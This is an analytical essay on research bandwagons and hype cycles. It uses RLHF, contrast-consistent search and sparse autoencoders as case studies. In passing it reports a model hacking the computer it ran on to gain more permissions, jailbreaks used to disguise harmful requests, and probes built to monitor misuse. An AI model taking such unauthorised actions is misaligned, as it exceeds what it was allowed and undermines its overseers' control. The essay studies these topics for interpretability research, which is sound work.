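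Shannon (1956), in *The Bandwagon*, wrote that people had perhaps exaggerated the importance of information theory beyond its accomplishments. He worried that the field's "somewhat artificial prosperity" could "collapse overnight" when people realised that a few exciting words did not solve all their problems. He thought many of its ideas would be useful in other fields, but only through slow experimental work. For example, only an experiment, not a theorem, could show that a person sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder. He also asked his own field to publish fewer and better papers.

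The editorial is good evidence of what one very well-informed person expected. Shannon's doubts are more convincing than a rival's would be because he had a lot to gain from the enthusiasm. But the editorial is poor evidence of why the boom ended, or even when. *TMI* claims that this and similar editorials had the intended effect, but gives no counts of papers or projects before and after. Even if work outside communication declined after 1956, people might have left because their applications were failing, as Shannon had predicted, rather than because he had asked them to be careful.

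Information theory itself did well. In *The Early Days of Information Theory*, Pierce (1973) judged that most papers on the subject through 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work, but that later research had produced useful results and ways of encoding messages. A boom can therefore attract a lot of worthless work to a sound idea. A correction might then remove the weaker applications and leave the core intact, but a single count of papers would not separate the two.

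### When a leading scientist dies

The deaths of leading scientists provide better evidence of cause and effect, because they remove a leader for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compared 3,076 small subfields around these scientists' recent papers with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists survived.

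After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so a subfield with 100 papers a year would have roughly 2 fewer from them and 8 more from others. Overall, the number of papers rose by an estimated 5.2%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

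Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had worked in other fields. These papers addressed the subfield's central questions but drew on different literature and tended not to cite the star. They were also disproportionately influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise. The death seems to have changed people's approach to the subject more than the number of people studying it.

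Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that star scientists had used their control of money or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Competition for credit could explain this, since researchers have little to gain from competing with someone who has much more talent, money and staff. In some subfields, the star's close-knit collaborators seem to have continued to discourage newcomers after the star died.

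The results explain less about why a whole topic goes out of fashion. In the raw data, activity in both the stars' subfields and the comparison subfields peaked about two years before the death and then declined, so the average subfield was already shrinking for reasons unrelated to the death. Part of this pattern may come from the method, because Azoulay and colleagues built each subfield around a paper from the star's last five years, and related papers probably date from around the same time.

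Unlike a failed test, a leader's death provides no new evidence about the approach, so we can't learn from it what happens when a leader stays and admits that a method has disappointed. Former collaborators may have published less because they lost a source of ideas and help, rather than because they changed their minds about the approach.

The study's title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier tests found little support for the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than newcomers. Their own results suggest that a different obstacle to change is that people with other ideas stay out of a subfield while its star is still there.

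## What happened to RLHF, contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that SAEs had disappointed them, about a year after making SAEs their main focus. Leading scientists rarely say this publicly about a method they helped popularize. RLHF and CCS also drew public criticism, but companies kept using RLHF, and researchers used the idea behind CCS in other methods.

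Nobody seems to have published a count of papers or projects for each method, so there is only indirect evidence of effort, such as teams' stated goals, dataset sizes and the dates of new variants.

### RLHF became standard despite its known limits

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of software agents playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. On several Atari games, agents trained this way did worse than agents trained on the game's own score, so the method was most attractive for tasks that have no score.

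In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, and used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT was less than a hundredth of the size. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers.

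Use of RLHF then grew quickly. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. In July 2023 Meta reported collecting over a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models.

It is harder to show that hopes for RLHF fell, because its developers had not promised much. In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, OpenAI wrote that it did not expect RLHF to be sufficient to align artificial general intelligence, and described it as a building block for other methods. When OpenAI announced its "superalignment" team in July 2023, it warned that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. This warning gave people less reason to expect RLHF alone to solve alignment, but OpenAI's position had hardly changed.

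The most thorough criticism, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), came out the same month. It reviewed over 250 papers and grouped RLHF's problems by whether they came from the human feedback, the reward model or the training that follows. Casper, Davies and colleagues thought researchers could fix some of these problems within RLHF, but considered others fundamental. For example, people cannot judge answers to very difficult questions well, even with better annotation software.

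Another fundamental problem is that a single reward model cannot represent people who disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones. The reward model would score blunt answers about 0.4 points higher, since σ(0.4) is about 0.6. A language model trained only to maximise the score would be blunt with everyone, including people who prefer gentle answers.

Casper and colleagues recommended combining RLHF with other safety measures, and companies kept using it. Its faults still affect products. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

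By 2026, companies were also working hard on reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. This has taken some attention away from human feedback. But software cannot check whether an answer is tactful or helpful, so developers still need people's preferences, or another model's imitation of them, to train much of what users notice.

### CCS lost its claim to find truth

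Burns and colleagues published contrast-consistent search (CCS) in December 2022 to address people's inability to judge answers to very difficult questions, which Casper and colleagues later called a fundamental problem.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) why passing the CCS test is no evidence that a probe has found truth. A probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever the property holds, and the reverse whenever it does not, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms of the CCS loss are zero.

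This proof covers probes that can compute any property. The CCS probe is linear, so it can only pick up properties that are easy to read from the model's activations, and truth might be the most prominent of these. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. In one, they asked models whether film reviews were positive and added a randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to each prompt. The probes often sorted the prompts by the added word.

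In another experiment, a fictional character called Alice gave an opinion of each review that was unrelated to the review's real sentiment. The CCS probes then tended to predict Alice's opinion. Probes trained with labels could still predict the real sentiment, so the model's activations contained that information, but CCS had found a different feature. Small changes to the prompt's wording also changed what the CCS probes found.

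The experiment with Alice is quite realistic, unlike the one that adds "Banana". Texts are full of people's opinions, and keeping track of them should help a model predict text. If nobody could answer a question, a researcher would not know whether the probe had found the truth or the opinion of someone like Alice.

Researchers kept parts of contrast-consistent search (CCS). In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and Belrose trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then looked for probes that could still recover the right answer. Their best probe used pairs of contrasting statements, as CCS does, but they trained it on labels.

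Work on label-free methods also continued. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label a set of examples. They searched for labels that avoid logical contradictions, as in CCS, and that the model can predict from one another, then trained the model on those labels. On one test of checking mathematical solutions and one of truthfulness, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels.

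This practical result is much better than that of CCS, but the method has a similar limit. Wen and colleagues found that it could not teach a model an arbitrary preference, such as liking poems that mention the sun, because it only finds concepts that are already salient to the model. If Alice's opinion is more salient to the model than the truth, nothing in the search for consistent labels obviously prevents the same mistake.

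CCS now seems to be mainly a reference point for this later work, and no company is known to have used it in a product. Expectations for it fell within about a year, but it is unknown whether research effort fell as fast.

### How SAEs became a main project of interpretability

In September 2023 Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A month later, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to break down a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features. Some features responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text.

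It was unclear whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would work on large models, and much of the work in 2024 tested this. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, reported training SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. For about a day, Anthropic let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version with this feature amplified so strongly that it mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

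The demonstration proved that the feature influenced what the model wrote, but not that SAEs were a good way to control a model, because a simple prompt can also get a model to talk about a bridge.

New SAE variants followed quickly. A timeline by Kantamneni and colleagues lists eight designs, six of which appeared between 26 April and 31 July 2024. They chose these designs for an experiment, so the list doesn't cover all work on SAEs, but it suggests how much of the effort went into improving the tool.

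When Google DeepMind's team named scaling SAEs as one of its two goals in April 2024, it already noted the main difficulty, which was that nobody had a "ground truth", a list of the concepts a language model really uses, to compare with an SAE's features. The team had tried training SAEs on artificial models whose workings it knew, but one kind proved hard to build and another too simple to be informative. Its attempts to steer models with SAE features worked better than existing methods in some cases and failed in others.

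In August 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues, who built it, reported using over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Researchers elsewhere could now study SAEs without paying to train them, and most of the later tests with disappointing results used this collection.

### The comparisons of early 2025

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other methods for detecting a concept in a text and steering a model towards it. For each of four layers, two in each of two models, they took 500 concepts from a public list of descriptions of Gemma Scope features. For detection, they measured how often a method gives a higher score to a text that contains the concept than to one that doesn't. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether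 it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes it 0.

| | Detection (chance = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
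| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

A simple subtraction of averages beat SAEs at both detection and steering, and prompting was more than five times as good as SAEs at steering. But the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature. So the SAEs often did contain a suitable feature, and much of the poor detection came from the feature descriptions, which another language model had written. Choosing features that were better at detection did not improve steering.

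In February 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues published their 113-dataset study, which found no average gain from SAE probes. They also tested what happens when the data changes after training. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on the same measure, but scored 0.64 on French translations. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate that the feature had learned an English phrase.

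These researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. In a post about the study, its lead authors Subhash and Josh wrote that they had repeatedly believed promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. In one case, they let SAE probes use the whole text instead of only its last token (a word or part of a word), and the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they built a baseline that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

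More than half of the apparent advantage came from comparing an improved SAE probe with an unimproved baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that, across eight SAE designs, newer ones performed slightly better at probing, but the trend was too small to distinguish from chance.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test that was narrower but closer to a practical safety problem. They wanted to detect harmful requests even when users disguise them with jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safeguards. They expected SAEs to do well because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and so should cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

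The probes' training data contained 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, with four kinds of jailbreak. The harmless prompts included alarming text with an innocent instruction, such as a request to count its words. The test data contained 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and new innocent instructions.

An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. SAE probes with about 20 features fitted it and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had predicted the reverse.

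They suspected that their SAEs had seen too little conversation, so they trained the SAEs further on chat data, which closed about half of the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These probes lost less than 0.003 points on familiar test data, but 0.048 on the new prompts, or 0.039 with the further-trained SAEs. The SAEs seem to have discarded information that hardly mattered until the jailbreaks changed.

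The linear probe did so well that the test could show SAEs to be worse or about as good, but not meaningfully better. Smith and colleagues would have counted a close result as encouraging, so this doesn't excuse the SAEs' weaker performance, but a harder task would have been a fairer comparison.

The team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. It planned to study differences between models, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. It said it would reconsider if someone made real progress on SAEs' core problems, and it encouraged others to work on those problems rather than on improving reconstruction accuracy.

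The announcement in March 2025 lowered expectations for SAEs and redirected some of the team's research. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December, a public collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models.

### What SAEs and their relatives still found

The day after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic published one of the most impressive results of this line of work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at some of its answers. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of one part of the model from that part's input, and so can show how one feature leads to another.

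"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examined how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found features for Texas active between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a plausible description, because changing an intermediate step changed the answer accordingly. But the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

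Whether Anthropic could be said to have moved on from SAE research depends on whether transcoders count as part of it. If they do, the original programme continued under a new name. Variants of RLHF that drop the reward model raise the same problem of definition.

SAEs also helped researchers find things they were not looking for. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied models that had learned a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and then behaved badly in general. They compared SAE features before and after this training and found one associated with toxic characters. Turning that feature up or down changed how badly the model behaved.

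Researchers could not have started this search with a labelled probe, because nobody knew to label a toxic character. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) made the general argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. In all the tests that SAEs lost, the researchers already knew which concept to detect or produce, which is when labels are most useful.

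Smith and colleagues found an example by accident when an SAE feature for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this flaw before training the linear probe, and doubted they would have noticed it with linear probes alone unless they had read through the data.

Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that responds to ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels, which often turned out to be wrong. About 25% of the labels were wrong when judged against a majority vote of three language models. An ordinary probe could find the same errors once they knew to look for them, but Subhash and Josh said that finding such problems was considerably easier with the existing SAE software.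 SAEs can therefore be useful for saving time on exploration, even if another tool could eventually reach the same result.

### SAEs in 2026

SAEs can score well on standard tests without having found the right features, according to two studies from 2026. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs and compared how easy their features were to describe with how well they steered a model. The rank correlation was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs would also be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

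Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much they changed the model's next-word predictions. This raised steering scores by about 53% on average over the best existing selection method, and the correlation between steering scores and interpretability disappeared. Making SAE features easier to describe may therefore have done little to help researchers steer models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations because the true features of real ones aren't known. They made each activation by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known features, and trained four kinds of SAE to recover those features. Some features occurred much more often than others, as they probably do in real models. All four SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, while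 the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

The distribution of feature frequencies helps explain the gap between 71% and 9%. Korznikov and colleagues drew each feature's frequency from a range between about 1 in 316,000 and 1 in 16, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The most common 9% of features therefore account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%, because the share of the top fraction f is roughly 1 − 10^(−4.3f). The SAEs recovered mostly common features, so they could reproduce much of the data while missing nearly all the rare ones.

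The common features that SAEs capture may be enough for a rough picture of what a model usually does. But someone looking for rare deception would be searching among the features that SAEs are most likely to miss.

In a simpler version where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another SAE design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200. Results differ so much between designs that a single figure for "SAEs" is misleading. The exact percentages would probably not carry over to a real model, because the artificial features occur independently of one another and a real model's features do not.

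Korznikov and colleagues also compared normal SAEs with deliberately weakened ones on real language models. In one weakened version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. On a test of editing facts in the model, it scored 0.73 and the normal SAE scored 0.72. If SAEs with nearly random features do about as well as normal ones, a good score on these tests cannot show that an SAE has found the model's real concepts.

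But "nearly random" understates how much these features could learn. Korznikov and colleagues required each feature to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so a feature could combine 0.8 of that direction with 0.6 of any direction at right angles to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When they fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variation reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of SAE. SAEs with completely fixed directions could still match a normal SAE, however, at 0.70 on a test of detecting concepts with a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues presented these results as a criticism of the tests and declined to give a verdict on SAEs.

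The most direct defence of SAEs appeared in May 2026. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that SAEs had done poorly on AxBench because their features were badly described. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches and used the tags as the new descriptions. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting was still better.

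Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with the old descriptions, to check that their set-up did not simply make high scores easier to get. These features did about as badly as in AxBench. So good labels and careful selection make a large difference, and the original SAE score was a poor measure of what the best features can do. Their selection method checked whether a feature affects the model's output, which could have favoured features that steer well, but leaving out this check made only a modest difference.

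However, Jørgensen and Hansen tested something different from AxBench. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and measured how well each method could produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen instead started with many possible concepts and kept those for which they found a good feature, so the concept a user needs may not be among them. The new method also requires labelled data, and a user who has labels can choose from several other methods.

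Jørgensen and Hansen wrote that optimism about SAEs had faded, and described steering with them as a kind of controlled damage to the model that makes it less useful in products. They see more promise in research, where changing a feature can confirm what it does. People evidently still work on SAEs in 2026, but expect less from them than in 2024.

### Linear probes gained use without a comparable boom

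Linear probes are much older than the SAE boom. Alain and Bengio used them in 2016 to study what the layers of a neural network represent, and researchers have used them steadily since. There was never a public demonstration of probes like Golden Gate Claude. Smith and colleagues underestimated them, expecting SAE probes to do better on new jailbreaks, and were surprised when linear probes succeeded in the harmful-request test.

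Probes are attractive for monitoring because they use activations the language model has already computed, so they add very little work. In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* that their work had informed the use of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. Engels had also been a lead researcher on the 113-dataset study of SAEs.

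Monitoring remained unsolved despite the near-perfect score on harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes performed badly when moved from short texts to very long ones, and had to design new kinds. They got the best balance of accuracy and cost by combining probes with a slower, more expensive language model that reads the text. Probes are also poor at steering, as the AxBench scores show. Companies adopted them because they do one limited job well and are cheap enough to run on every request.

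## Which model's predictions fit these cases?

Ordinary learning explains more of what happened to RLHF, CCS and SAEs than the bandwagon, hype-cycle or cascade models do. But it doesn't easily explain the time researchers spent improving SAEs before they checked what SAEs were good for, which the bandwagon model explains better.

No source has tested these predictions, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from evidence that people gathered for other purposes.

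| Prediction | RLHF | CCS | SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon: people join because the work is cheap and doable, even if the evidence is weak | Fails | Cannot tell | Fits |
| Bandwagon: effort continues after expectations fall | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Fits in part |
| Hype cycle: expectations fall sharply from a peak | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| Hype cycle: expectations later rise again | Cannot tell | Fails so far | Cannot tell |
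| Cascade: hardly anyone tests the popular choice or works on alternatives | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cascade: a little news reverses the consensus | Fails | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Ordinary learning: expectations follow test results | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Ordinary learning: people run the obvious tests early | Fits | Fits | Fits in part |

### SAEs as a package

SAEs resemble Fujimura's standardized package quite closely. The theory was that a language model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. The tools were software for training SAEs, free collections of trained SAEs such as Gemma Scope, courses, and Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can type a sentence and see which features activate. Together, the theory and tools made many problems doable. A newcomer could download an SAE and label its features, or change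 the training method and see whether reconstruction improved. Such projects almost always produce a result, as sequencing an oncogene does.

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of direction, he says that in early 2024 its measures of success were mediocre but appealing, because they gave the team a number to try to improve. He doubts he learned much in those six months.

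Mentoring helped spread the package. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders Bubble Has Popped, but They Are Still Promising*, attributes much of the boom to Nanda's charisma and the many excited young people he mentored. Garriga-Alonso is an interpretability researcher but says he did not follow the peak as it happened, so his account is partly a reconstruction. Other alignment researchers have suggested that newcomers choose interpretability because its projects are well defined and give quick feedback, or because it teaches skills that lead to well-paid jobs in machine learning. Fujimura heard similar reasons from people who joined the oncogene bandwagon.

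The dates fit the prediction less well. Of the eight SAE designs that Kantamneni and colleagues list, six appeared between late April and the end of July 2024. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, the largest free collection, in August, so it cannot have caused that burst. Training software and feature browsers may have done so, but nobody seems to have published paper counts alongside these tools' release dates. The table's "fits" therefore rests on the other half of the prediction, that people joined while the evidence was weak. DeepMind's team acknowledged in April 2024 that it had no ground truth for checking SAE features.

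Gemma Scope may have done more for the correction than for the boom. Enthusiasts were willing to spend months training SAEs, but sceptics had little reason to build an expensive tool that they expected to fail. Gemma Scope's free SAEs let sceptics and undecided researchers test the method too, and most of the disappointing comparisons used them. Fujimura treats accessible tools as a cause of growth, but here they also made it easier to find out that the popular method was worse than a simple one.

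RLHF does not fit the first prediction, at least among the companies whose adoption is documented. Meta paid for over a million human comparisons, which is not cheap, after InstructGPT and ChatGPT had shown that the method worked.

### Did the tools hold people in place?

CCS was easy to try but never had shared tools like those for SAEs. A CCS probe is trained on one model and one set of questions, so there was little to download or browse. If shared tools help keep a method popular, hopes for CCS should have faded faster than hopes for SAEs, and they did. About a year passed between the CCS paper and the public demonstration that its probes might not find truth, compared with about 18 months between the SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues and DeepMind's announcement.

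But this compares only two methods, and they differ in other ways. CCS rested on one main claim, which a good counterexample could badly damage. SAEs had many possible uses, so someone who saw them fail at one could reasonably try another. The dates also concern only expectations, and nobody has measured whether researchers stopped working on CCS sooner.

DeepMind's behaviour is harder for the bandwagon account to explain, because on that account, putting so many resources into an approach should make it hard to leave. The team used over a fifth as much computation to build Gemma Scope as training GPT-3 took, but gave SAE research lower priority seven months after the release.

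Perhaps the investment did not commit the team to the method. The team had already spent the money, and a finished collection needs little upkeep. Its members could also use their skill at reading and comparing activations to build probes or study how two models differ. And a company team, unlike many of the laboratories Fujimura studied, does not depend on a grant for a particular method. A university group with three years of funding for SAEs might have stayed with the method longer, but no such comparison exists.

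Other groups also moved to neighbouring topics. According to Garriga-Alonso, Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and began to break down a model's weights instead of its activations. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, two researchers from the interpretability company Goodfire explain their shift from SAEs to the geometric structure of a model's internal representations. Tumour virologists had likewise moved to a subject where their expertise was still useful.

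Some work on SAEs continued after high hopes for them had faded. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after its announcement, and Jørgensen and Hansen were still improving SAE steering in 2026 while writing that optimism about SAEs had faded. Fujimura's account implies this lag, but it would also appear if people were finishing existing projects or still thought SAEs worth some work.

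### A fall in expectations without a clear recovery

Of these cases, RLHF fits the hype cycle least. Its developers warned early that it would not be enough for very capable systems, so expectations never rose high enough to collapse, and companies kept using it throughout.

CCS went through the peak and the fall of the hype cycle. Almost three years after Farquhar and colleagues criticized CCS, researchers still borrow its ideas, but there is no sign of renewed hope that CCS itself can find truth. The curve predicts a recovery, but failing to recover would be normal for a technology, since *The Economist* estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough never do.

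The case for an SAE recovery depends on recent praise. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as a "valuable tool" and presents a new variant from the company's fellowship programme. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, call SAEs and transcoders important tools but note that researchers disagree on how to measure their interpretability.

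Praise is evidence of a recovery only if it comes from people who had lost hope. Anthropic never announced that it had lost faith in SAEs, and people who write papers about a tool usually think it is important. Nanda is a better case, because his team publicly lowered its expectations. In March 2025 he thought that most of the interesting applications of SAEs were in discovery and suggesting hypotheses. In his later talk he called them "pretty great" for that purpose, but repeated that simple methods beat them when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. His tone was warmer, but his assessment was about the same. Peng and colleagues had made the same distinction in June 2025.

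So SAEs now seem to have a narrower role, and hopes for them have not risen again. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example from the system card (a safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used an SAE to study the model's overly aggressive actions, such as hacking the computer it was running on to get more permissions. The active features included some for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure. When researchers suppressed the features for risk and unsafe code, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to decide against dangerous actions. The SAE helped researchers understand the behavior but did not give them a simple way to fix it.

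Calling this narrower role a plateau of productivity does little to support the hype-cycle curve, because the label would fit almost any method that somebody still uses.

The answer also depends on whether one charts hopes for a whole field or for a single method. *The Story So Far* describes excitement about interpretability in 2023, disappointment in 2024 and 2025, and renewed excitement about newer tools such as the activation verbalizer, an AI model that learns to describe another model's activations in plain English. A chart of hopes for interpretability would therefore show a recovery that a chart of hopes for SAEs might not. Anyone testing the hype cycle has to choose which to chart before looking at the data.

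### One announcement or many results?

Garriga-Alonso thinks DeepMind's announcement was the turning point. He had already seen doubts accumulate. SAEs reconstructed activations poorly, Sharkey's group had left, and Heap and colleagues (2025) had found that SAEs with automatically written feature descriptions seemed to work about as well on models with random weights as on trained ones. After the announcement, people told him SAEs don't work and implied he should work on something else. He considers this an overcorrection, though he says SAEs never helped his own research.

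Nanda has denied that his own change of mind was so sudden. In an online exchange about the announcement, he said that the harmful-request test was only one factor, though an emotionally salient one. He also listed several other failures on practical tasks, a growing number of known faults in SAEs, and successes that were few and seemed niche, contrived or limited to discovery. Members of his team disagreed about how much weight the harmful-request test deserved.

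Both accounts can be true because they are about different people. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident (odds of 4 to 1) that SAEs will become very useful. Four independent studies then report failures, and each halves the odds. Someone who has read all four is now at odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. DeepMind then announces a fifth failure and says the five together have changed its plans. This reader should halve the odds only once more, to 1 to 8, or 11%.

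Someone who has read none of the studies should also end at 11% confidence, but will drop there from 80% in one day. For that person, the announcement is the turning point, and following it is sensible. Someone who has already read the four studies would be wrong to treat DeepMind's conclusion as separate evidence as strong as all five results combined, because that counts four of them twice and leaves a confidence of less than 1%.

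A large reaction to one announcement therefore does not show that people were copying blindly. Some evidence suggests that they received a simplified message. Garriga-Alonso writes that Smith and colleagues stopped work on SAEs and turned to probes, but they said they were not committing to giving up on SAEs, and they did not list probes among their new directions. If an expert remembers a simplified version, people further from the work probably do too.

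But followers could also get reasons. In *Can Somebody ELI5 How Much I Should Update* (ELI5 is short for "explain like I'm five"), a reader asked how seriously to take the finding about random models. One person who replied had looked at the paper's appendix and found that all three sample features from the random models responded to single tokens. They also passed on other researchers' view that the method used to describe features explained part of the result. In the basic cascade model, people see only what others choose, but this reader also got an argument they could check.

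The cascade account has more trouble explaining the boom itself, because it predicts that hardly anyone would have worked against the consensus. In *How Useful Is Mechanistic Interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, the first SAE results had made one participant somewhat more hopeful, but they were still sceptical. Others kept working on linear probes. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed weak theoretical foundations among the problems of methods that decompose a model into parts. Nanda and Garriga-Alonso were both among that paper's 29 authors, so their agreement about the weaknesses of SAEs counts for less than two independent opinions.

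RLHF's popularity was not fragile, since companies kept using it after a critical review of over 250 papers. CCS lost its reputation after strong counterexamples, which would have changed minds whether or not people had been copying each other.

### Did the probing test address the main hope?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-request test run by Nanda's team did not address the main claims for SAEs, which were that they represent concepts crisply and might break a model's activations down completely. He thought even a perfect SAE might not make a better detector than an ordinary linear probe.

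A simple example illustrates his reasoning. Suppose an SAE perfectly separates "asks for something dangerous", "is framed as fiction" and "is polite". All of these concepts are already in the activations, and an ordinary probe can use any weighted combination of them, so the SAE adds no information. It can help only by making the probe less likely to rely on irrelevant concepts. In DeepMind's test, the ordinary probe scored about 0.999 on unfamiliar data, which left hardly any such mistakes for the SAE to correct.

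Nanda replied that a complete, crisp decomposition should still have done better than the SAEs did. He would have accepted a result slightly worse than the linear probe's, but he took a large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. His team's evidence that the SAEs had discarded information needed for new jailbreaks supports this view.

Another participant suggested that the SAE might have captured the model's own concept of harm, which may agree with the benchmark's labels 98% of the time. Such an SAE would lose a few points as a detector of harm but would be a better guide to the model's behaviour. A fairer test would measure whether SAE features predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. This is a good suggestion, but it is little help to someone who needs to detect the harmful requests themselves.

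The test is decent evidence about SAEs as practical detectors and weaker evidence about SAEs as a way to understand a model. People who cite DeepMind's report as proof that "SAEs don't work" conflate these two uses.

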